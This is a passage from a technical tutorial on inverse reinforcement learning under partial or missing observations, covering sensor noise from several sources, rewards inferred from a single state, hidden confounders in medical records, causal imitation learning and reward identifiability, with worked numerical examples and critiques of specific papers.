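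A prior is much less likely to mislead when the records are informative. With the microphone that is right 80% of the time, each run adds an average of 0.194 to the log-likelihood of ln 2 relative to −ln 2, so about 15 runs are enough to outweigh the 16-to-1 prior.

### Readings from the wrong source

So far, every reading has come from the demonstrator, even when it was noisy. In a real packing shed, a camera set up to detect a blue gripper may pick up a worker's blue shirt instead. Bogert and Doshi (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, model these other sources, but someone has to list them in advance.

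Each reading gets a hidden label for its source. The vision system supplies a first guess, η, which is a probability for each source based on clues such as the size of a patch of colour. The learner then samples the hidden quantities in turn:

1. For each reading, it draws a source with probability proportional to η(source) times the chance that this source would produce the reading.
2. For each time step, it draws the demonstrator's state and then its action, given the neighbouring steps and the readings currently labelled as the demonstrator's.
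3. After many passes, it updates its estimates of what readings each source produces, and repeats.

The samples give a distribution over trajectories, which the learner uses to compute the filled-in averages for EM. Step 2 uses the current policy. The policy also affects the labels, because whether a reading looks like the demonstrator's depends on where the learner thinks the demonstrator was.

In the three rooms, suppose the microphone picks up the demonstrator 60% of the time and a passer-by the other 40%, and the passer-by is equally likely to cause "near" or "far". After a run that ended in room 2, the chance of "far" is

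0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

After a run that ended in room 0, it is 0.32. Summing out the label thus has the same effect as lowering the microphone's accuracy from 80% to 68%. Inverting the observation matrix still gives the right average, but the learner needs about 10 times as many runs as one that sees every room, rather than 3.4 times as many.

Step 3 risks confusing errors in the observation model with differences in the demonstrator's behavior, because the learner fits the observation model and the reward to the same records. In the rooms without a passer-by, the microphone reports "far" on 68% of the unseen runs. This fits a share of 0.8 in room 2 with a microphone that is right 80% of the time, and equally well a share of 0.2 with a microphone that is right 20% of the time. The camera data are consistent with both shares, so only prior knowledge of the microphone can decide between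 them. Bogert and Doshi get this knowledge by first recording the demonstrator with everything else removed and counting the readings it produces in each state.

The method was tested on a five-by-five grid, with 20 runs and 40 readings per step, divided evenly on average among the demonstrator and up to 13 other sources. With 13 others, about three readings per step came from the demonstrator. A learner that attributed every reading to the demonstrator quickly became inaccurate as sources were added. A learner that knew every observation model exactly, but had no clues about which source produced which reading, did very well with up to six other sources. With 13 others, the full method, with η usually favouring the true source, did nearly as well as a learner that saw the true trajectories.

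The second test was a simulated onion-sorting arm with three other sources: a person in a blue shirt, people in the foreground, and onions that the arm wasn't sorting. A mirror behind the arm gave the camera a second view when someone blocked the first. With useful values of η, the error was very low after four or more sorted onions. More demonstrations did not reduce the error when the values were uniform, nor did they reduce the error of a learner that picked the most likely state and action at each step. The method therefore depends heavily on the vision system's clues, which Bogert and Doshi set by hand. They report no test without the mirror, so its contribution is unknown.

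### A reward from a single state

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) considers a learner that has even less information, only a summary of each run. Computing the likelihood exactly means summing over every path that could have produced the summary, which takes a lot of computation, so the paper also offers approximations based on simulated runs.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, study an extreme case of this, in which the learner sees one state and nothing that led to it. In their example, a household robot arrives in a room where Alice has been living and finds a vase intact on a route she might have taken. She might well have broken the vase by now if she hadn't cared about it, so finding it intact suggests that she does.

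Only the final state s₀ is observed and the whole past is hidden, so the gradient is the limiting case of Fisher's identity. For each possible past, the learner computes how the weights should change if that past were the demonstration, then averages these changes using the current model's probabilities. Dynamic programming can compute this average without listing the pasts, provided the environment is small and its dynamics are known.

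A simplified version shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. Suppose Alice has made n trips, each time choosing between two equally good routes, one of which would break the vase. If w is the weight on breaking it, she takes the safe route with probability 1/(1 + e^w), and the vase survives all n trips with probability (1 + e^w)⁻ⁿ. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

−n × e^w / (1 + e^w),

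which is negative for every w. The likelihood keeps rising as w falls, so only a prior can stop it. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable weight is −0.40 after one trip and −1.63 after ten. The robot sees the same intact vase in both cases. If neither route goes near the vase, it survives with probability 1 whatever Alice wants, and the weight stays at the prior mean of 0.

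Shah and colleagues found the same patterns in small grid environments. They added the inferred reward to an incomplete instruction, such as going to a purple door. The robot avoided the vase and a fragile toy train. It also harvested apples after seeing two in a basket, although its instructions specified no reward. But when the vase was far from any sensible route for Alice, the robot inferred a weight close to zero for the vase and broke it.

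That last problem went away when the robot didn't know where Alice had started. It treated every starting place as equally likely, so it considered journeys she never made in which her shortest route would have broken the vase, and so learned to avoid it. When the robot assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated Alice's interest in apples, because collecting only two in 100 steps implied that she didn't want them much.

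Some preferences remained indistinguishable. In one environment, a battery was missing and the train was running. The robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations predict nearly the same final state.

Shah and colleagues also tried sampling weights from the posterior instead of looking for the best ones. Sampling was slower and noisier, but it can show when several rewards fit. But they reduced the samples to their mean, which discards that information. In the three rooms with a prior centred on zero, the posterior is symmetric and its mean is 0. A weight of 0 fits the camera's records worse than either ln 2 or −ln 2.

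For larger problems, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample the past instead of summing over it. They train one network to predict the previous action from the current state and another to predict the previous state. Starting from s₀, the learner runs these networks backward to produce a plausible past, then runs the current policy forward from where that past began. Averaged over many runs, the feature total of the backward runs is the filled-in average, and that of the forward runs is the model average. The gradient is the filled-in average minus the model average.

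Lindner and colleagues get this simple difference by dropping the term for luck from the exact gradient, arguing that it averages to zero. The term averages to zero over complete demonstrations, but not necessarily over pasts chosen because they end in s₀. Suppose Alice has only one available action, which leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the robot finds her in B. She made no choice, so the exact gradient is zero. Without the luck term, the gradient is the features of B minus the average for A and B, so the robot infers that she prefers B. The term is always zero in deterministic environments, including the simulated physics in their experiments.

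Those experiments used simulated bodies such as a two-legged "cheetah". The method recovered fairly good performance from a few observed states, and in some cases it reproduced a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single state. Each state included the joints' speeds as well as their positions, so it contained more information about the recent past than a photograph would. The learner used no information about the starting state. Lindner and colleagues warn that it could therefore settle on a past in which nothing happened and a policy that does nothing, though they did not see this in their tests.

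*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests treating the observed state as if the person had chosen it directly, so the learner does not have to simulate or sum over possible pasts. An untrodden carpet then counts as a choice to keep the carpet clean. However, the learner still needs to know which other states the person could have brought about.

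## When the records leave out what the demonstrator knew

The learners described so far had information about what their observations left out. The drone's learner had a map of the forest, and the learner with the microphone had the probability that it would mishear. Other datasets lack a variable that guided every choice the demonstrator made, and the learner may have no information that the variable exists.

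*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. But the dataset doesn't record blood pressure, so it shows only that otherwise similar patients got B three quarters of the time and A the rest. Conventional IRL might infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors err. The records are equally consistent with every doctor choosing correctly, using information the dataset leaves out.

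A log-linear model reproduces these records exactly if the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by ln 3, or about 1.10. To see what this is worth, suppose that the right treatment earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The doctors earn 1 per patient. A learner that plans with the fitted reward gives everyone B and earns 0.75. A learner that copies the doctors' frequencies, giving B to a random three quarters of patients, earns

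0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

This second learner matches every recorded feature average but still does much worse than the doctors. Matching features guarantees equal reward only when the true reward depends on the listed features alone, and here it depends on treatment and blood pressure together. But if B really were best for everyone, giving everyone B would improve on the doctors. So whether a planner trained on the records should overrule the doctors depends on which of the two explanations is right.

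Economists' standard models treat people as choosing optimally on information that the analyst only partly sees, which makes their choices look random, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each option has a reward plus a shock known only to the person choosing. If the shocks follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as in maximum entropy IRL. The gap of ln 3 then describes doctors who never err. However, the standard version draws a new shock for every decision, so it doesn't fit hidden information that persists, such as a patient's blood pressure, which may stay low for days.

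Repeated decisions could reveal such persistence. If doctors slip independently a quarter of the time, two treatments of the same patient agree 62.5% of the time. If doctors choose treatments based on a blood pressure that doesn't change, the two treatments always agree. They would also always agree if a quarter of the doctors wrongly preferred A and each patient kept the same doctor. Repeated decisions can therefore rule out independent slips without showing that the doctors were right.

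### A hidden choice that leaves no trace

Unrecorded blood pressure still makes the recorded treatments vary, but a hidden choice may have no effect on the records, and then no method can infer the preference behind it.

Suppose that a camera now covers all three rooms, but the demonstrator also decides whether to switch on a lamp, which the camera can't detect. The reward is θ × room number + w × lamp, where lamp is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The model's probability for a room and a lamp setting is

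e^(θ × room) / (1 + e^θ + e^(2θ)) × e^(w × lamp) / (1 + e^w).

The records include only the room, so the learner adds up the probabilities for the two lamp settings. The second fraction then sums to 1, which removes w from the likelihood. The learner can still find that θ = ln 2, but the records contain no information about w.

This is easy to miss because EM returns a definite number. If w starts at 1, the E-step puts the lamp on in e/(1 + e) = 73.1% of runs, and the M-step returns 1, the weight that reproduces that share. If w starts at −3, the share is 4.7% and the fitted weight is −3. Every starting weight is a solution, so EM stops there after one round.

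Maximum entropy also gives a definite answer, w = 0, because the highest-entropy distribution that matches the room frequencies has the lamp on in half the runs. As a reward, w = 0 means that the demonstrator doesn't care about the lamp, which is different from not knowing what they prefer. The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the lamp can be off, dim or bright, the same rule has it on in two thirds of the runs.

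A better algorithm would not help, because a demonstrator with w = 3 and one with w = −3 produce exactly the same distribution of records. Any rule that computes a weight from the records must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Moving probability from "lamp on" to "lamp off" in any room is a direction in the null space of the observation matrix.

The weight can be recovered when the records include a visible correlate of the hidden feature, as when the duration of each grab gave evidence of a hidden grip. Suppose a light sensor in the corridor reports "light" on 90% of runs with the lamp on and on 20% of runs with it off. If the demonstrator uses the lamp on three quarters of runs, the sensor reports "light" on 72.5% of them. The same correction as for the microphone recovers the lamp's share of 0.75, which gives w = ln 3. EM now reaches this weight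 from any start. For example, if the weight starts at 0, the first round moves it to about 0.51.

The learner can do this only if its model includes the lamp. Otherwise, nothing in the model connects the sensor's readings to what the demonstrator wanted.

### Measuring how much might be missing

Benac and colleagues assume that the demonstrators, whom they call experts, act almost optimally, and ask how much hidden information would make the recorded actions look almost optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL (MP-IRL), does not recover the missing variable.

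Each trajectory n gets a set of numbers zₙ that stands for everything missing from its record. The ideal problem is:

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ over the zₙ and the reward parameters θ

subject to Σₙ,ₜ (distance between the recorded action aₙₜ and the optimal policy given zₙ and xₙₜ) ≤ ζ,

where xₙₜ is the recorded part of the state and ζ is the mismatch that the analyst will tolerate. With every zₙ at zero, this is conventional IRL. At the other extreme, zₙ could spell out the whole sequence of actions and bring the mismatch down to zero.

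The size of zₙ means nothing if the reward can rescale it. In a reward that contains φ × z, halving z and doubling φ changes no behaviour, so z could be made as small as one liked. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing how z enters the reward:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Here r̄ is a base reward that all trajectories share, and κ is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at a centre μₖ in the recorded state space and decreases with distance from it. Each coefficient zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is a bonus or penalty for taking action a near μₖ, and it applies only to trajectory n. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

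The algorithm has two phases. In phase 1 it keeps every zₙ at zero and fits the base reward, along with a network called a critic that estimates the long-run value of each action. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded actions and penalises violations of the Bellman equation, which ties long-run values to rewards. In phase 2 the algorithm freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients, the centres and the critic. Phase 2 adds two penalties:

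- A sparsity penalty on the coefficients keeps them small and pushes those of unneeded centres towards zero.
- An anchoring penalty keeps the critic's values at z = 0 close to those from phase 1, so that any improvement has to come from the coefficients.

Freezing the base reward means that the result is not the minimum in the ideal problem. Take the blood-pressure example with one decision per patient and one centre, and require every recorded treatment to have a probability of at least 0.99. That takes a reward gap of ln 99, about 4.60. Phase 1 gives B an advantage of 1.10, so each patient who got B needs a perturbation of 3.50 and each patient who got A needs one of 5.69. The average is

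0.75 × 3.50 + 0.25 × 5.69 ≈ 4.05.

Choosing the base reward and the perturbations together would give B an advantage of 4.60 in the base reward. Only the patients who got A would then need a perturbation, of 9.19, and the average perturbation would be 2.30. The frozen version is easier to interpret, because its coefficients explain only what the recorded variables could not, but its perturbations can be much larger than the smallest possible.

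### What the perturbations found

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated brain-cancer treatment, and records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

In the simplest navigation task, an agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden yes/no variable. The learner sees only the agent's position. Two longer tasks add a second turn. In the dependent version, one hidden variable sets both turns, so the agent goes left twice or right twice. In the independent version, each turn has its own hidden variable. Away from the turns, conventional IRL was almost always correct, so the navigation rows below show accuracy only in the regions where the agent has to decide.

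| Task and what the learner saw | Accuracy, conventional IRL | Accuracy, MP-IRL | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two dependent turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
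| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The perturbations also appeared in sensible places. In navigation, they clustered around the turns, and trajectories with the same hidden variables got similar coefficients. In the cancer simulator with time only, conventional IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and MP-IRL put large perturbations near those months. An analyst could use the locations of large perturbations to decide which measurements to start collecting.

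The accuracy figures measure fit rather than prediction, because MP-IRL fits each trajectory's coefficients to that trajectory's own actions. Benac and colleagues describe no held-out set, and a new patient would have no coefficients. In intensive care, where accuracy rose from 63% to 89%, 30 centres and four possible treatments make 120 coefficients per stay. The data contain about 100,000 decisions from 1,684 stays, or about 59 per stay, so there are about twice as many coefficients as decisions, although the sparsity penalty limits how closely they can fit the data. In the blood-pressure example, separate coefficients for each patient could reproduce every treatment even if the doctors had chosen at random.

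It is also unclear how many of the decisions the evaluation covers. Whenever the policy's most probable action differs from the recorded one, the recorded action has a probability of at most one half and adds at least ln 2 to the negative log-likelihood. Mismatches on 36.8% of 100,000 decisions would add at least 25,500, but the paper reports a total of 12,407 for conventional IRL. The evaluation may have used only some of the stays, though MP-IRL could score only stays for which it had fitted coefficients.

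Benac and colleagues compare their 90% with the 50–60% that the strongest earlier methods achieved on the same task. That comparison is unfair if the earlier methods had to predict treatments without first fitting numbers to each stay. A better test would be to fit zₙ to the first half of a stay and predict the treatments in the second half, since zₙ is supposed to represent context for the whole stay.

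The size of z is the more interesting result, but in most of the table it rises as conventional IRL gets worse. In the cancer and intensive-care rows, the settings rank in the same order by the size of z as by conventional IRL's error rate. The two-turn navigation tasks are the exception. Conventional IRL did equally badly on both, but the sizes of z were 1.1 and 2.7. Benac and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of hidden variables, which is one in the dependent task and two in the independent one.

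The penalty, however, adds up coefficients within each trajectory rather than counting variables, and an agent that turns left twice faces the same map and the same penalty in both tasks. The dependent turns always go the same way, so another possible explanation is that one broad bonus for moving left might serve for both. In half the independent trajectories, the two turns go in opposite directions and would need separate bonuses. A task in which a single hidden variable meant either left then right or right then left would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such task. Each experiment used one set of demonstrations, and the results have no error bars.

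### If the experts are not always right

The method assumes that the experts are close to optimal, and its output can't be used to test that assumption. In the blood-pressure example, the records are identical whether a quarter of the doctors err or all of them respond to an unrecorded variable, so the average perturbation is 4.05 in both cases. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an analyst who trusts the data more than the doctors should prefer the explanation that some doctors err.

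Their experiments don't show how the method behaves when the premise is false. The experiments include no simulation in which the learner sees everything and the expert sometimes makes mistakes, which would show how much "missing information" the method estimates when none is missing. The cancer experiments can't show this either, because they always hide at least one variable. The 5.63 for intensive care with all recorded features could therefore reflect bedside observations that never reached the database, disagreements between doctors, errors, or a mixture of these.

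This is an instance of a wider difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's earlier result that a learner inferring both a reward and a model of the demonstrator's decision-making from the same behaviour always has degenerate solutions, even if it prefers simple explanations. The learner needs information beyond the behaviour to determine how competent the demonstrator is. For the doctors, that could be patients' outcomes, or a sample of cases in which somebody went back and measured the blood pressure.

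### What a causal diagram adds

Researchers have separately studied whether a learner can match an expert's performance despite the missing variable. Blood pressure is an unobserved confounder because it influences both the doctor's action and its outcome but is not in the records.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The drones record speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate. In the paper's numerical version, the driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. The recordings show the driver accelerating half the time, whatever the speeds and positions, and a learner that reproduces this pattern perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

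Inferring a reward doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the driver responds to a car horn that the drone can't hear, and again always gets a reward of 1. Every recorded combination of action and traffic therefore has an average reward of 1. A learner infers that the action makes no difference, and the policy it derives gets a reward of 0.5.

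Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if some policy, computed from the records alone, achieves it in every world consistent with a given causal diagram. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For a single decision, they prove that performance is imitable if and only if holding some set of recorded variables fixed removes every connection between action and reward except through the action's own effects. The tail light example fails this test because the light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If it affected only the action, the learner could match the driver's performance by copying how often the driver takes each action in each traffic situation.

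Their theorem uses only the diagram, but they show that the data in a particular case can sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for imitating sequences of decisions. Ruan and colleagues adapt the approach to IRL, where a learner that knows something about the form of the reward may outperform an expert who makes mistakes.

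Without a helpful diagram, the outlook is worse. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if hidden variables may affect actions, rewards and transitions alike, no policy is sure to match the expert. For any policy, some world consistent with the records has the expert doing better. They do find limits on how bad things can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward R(s, a) from always taking action a in state s satisfies

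P(a | s) × R̃(s, a) ≤ R(s, a) ≤ P(a | s) × R̃(s, a) + 1 − P(a | s),

where P(a | s) is how often the expert chose a, and R̃(s, a) is the average reward on those occasions. If the doctors are always right, R̃ is 1 for both treatments. Giving everyone B then earns between 0.75 and 1, and giving everyone A earns between 0.25 and 1. The learner should give everyone B, which is what conventional IRL recommends too, but it now knows that this could be wrong for up to a quarter of patients. If the hidden variable distorts only the rewards or only the transitions, a similar worst-case calculation can sometimes find a policy that is sure to match the expert.

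### Using history, and discarding misleading variables

In longer tasks, the demonstrator's earlier actions may reveal part of what it knew. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) train a model to infer the demonstrator's hidden information.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knew from noise that nobody saw. An airline's pricing experts know about seasons and events that the dataset lacks, and fluctuating costs also move the recorded prices without the experts' knowledge. Shao and colleagues model each recorded action as

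aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ,

where π_E is the expert's policy, uₜ is what only the expert saw, and εₜ is the noise. The recent history can predict εₜ, so a learner that simply predicts actions from history copies some of the noise. They assume that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to today's. The learner then looks for a policy π_h that satisfies

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the full history up to step t and hₜ₋ₖ is the part that ended k steps earlier. The noise averages to zero given that older history, which leaves the best prediction of the expert's intended action. The hidden uₜ remains unidentifiable, so the method yields a policy and no account of what the expert knew.

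Sometimes the remedy is to ignore a variable that the records do include. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate an ant-like robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, so an ordinary learner relies on it and runs into walls when the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues use the causal diagram to drop the compass and keep position, joint angles and speeds.

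Their two algorithms reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure stayed near 0%. Earlier causal methods reached 85–89% in a medium-sized maze, but only 13–71% in a large one. The new algorithms search for misleading variables within a short window of time steps instead of the whole run, which is valid if influences fade quickly and the causal structure stays the same over time. Someone still has to supply the causal diagram, which can include an unmeasured variable only if someone has thought of it.

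### Ambiguity that remains with complete records

Even complete records don't fully determine the reward, though the ambiguity is milder. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much can be inferred about the reward from a policy under the usual models of behaviour. If the demonstrator chooses better actions with higher probability, as in maximum causal entropy IRL, its policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average the same. Neither affects which of two policies is better in that environment. The policy of a demonstrator that always takes an optimal action is less informative, because it shows which action is best but usually not how the others compare.

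Economists reached much of this result early. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the potential-shaping ambiguity to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because choice probabilities depend only on differences in long-run value between actions in the same state. An analyst can pick one reward from the family by convention, but this doesn't identify which one the demonstrator had. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards in places the expert never goes are also free to vary.

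These differences start to matter when the environment changes. Suppose the delivery robot can leave the hall by a ramp or a lift, both of which lead to the dock, where it unloads. Two rewards explain its behaviour equally well:

| | Ramp | Lift | Unloading at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 6 | 5 | −5 |

Under both rewards, a trip by ramp totals 1 and a trip by lift totals 0. Now suppose the lift leads to a yard where the trip ends without unloading. The ramp is still better under reward 1, by 1 to 0, but the lift is now better under reward 2, by 5 to 1. Rawat and Rust point out that econometricians worry about such disagreements more than most IRL researchers do, because they estimate rewards mainly to predict how people will respond to changes such as a new tax.

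One response is to keep every reward that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set. For each possible decision, they find the reward in the set that would make the loss largest, and then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss measures how uninformative the data are for the intended purpose.

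In the three rooms with the original camera over room 1, the feasible weights are ln 2 and −ln 2. A robot that heads for room 0 or room 2 risks losing 2 ln 2, about 1.39, while one that heads for room 1 loses ln 2 whichever weight is true, so a cautious robot goes to room 1. If the learner had to report a single weight and its loss were the distance from the true weight, the safest choice would be 0. That weight does not fit the records, and Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest reward to report can lie outside the feasible set.

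This protection works only if the feasible set contains the true reward. In the blood-pressure example, a learner that assumes the usual log-linear behaviour infers that B's advantage is exactly ln 3. B is best under every reward in its feasible set, so the calculated worst-case loss from giving everyone B is zero, even though B is the wrong treatment for a quarter of the patients.
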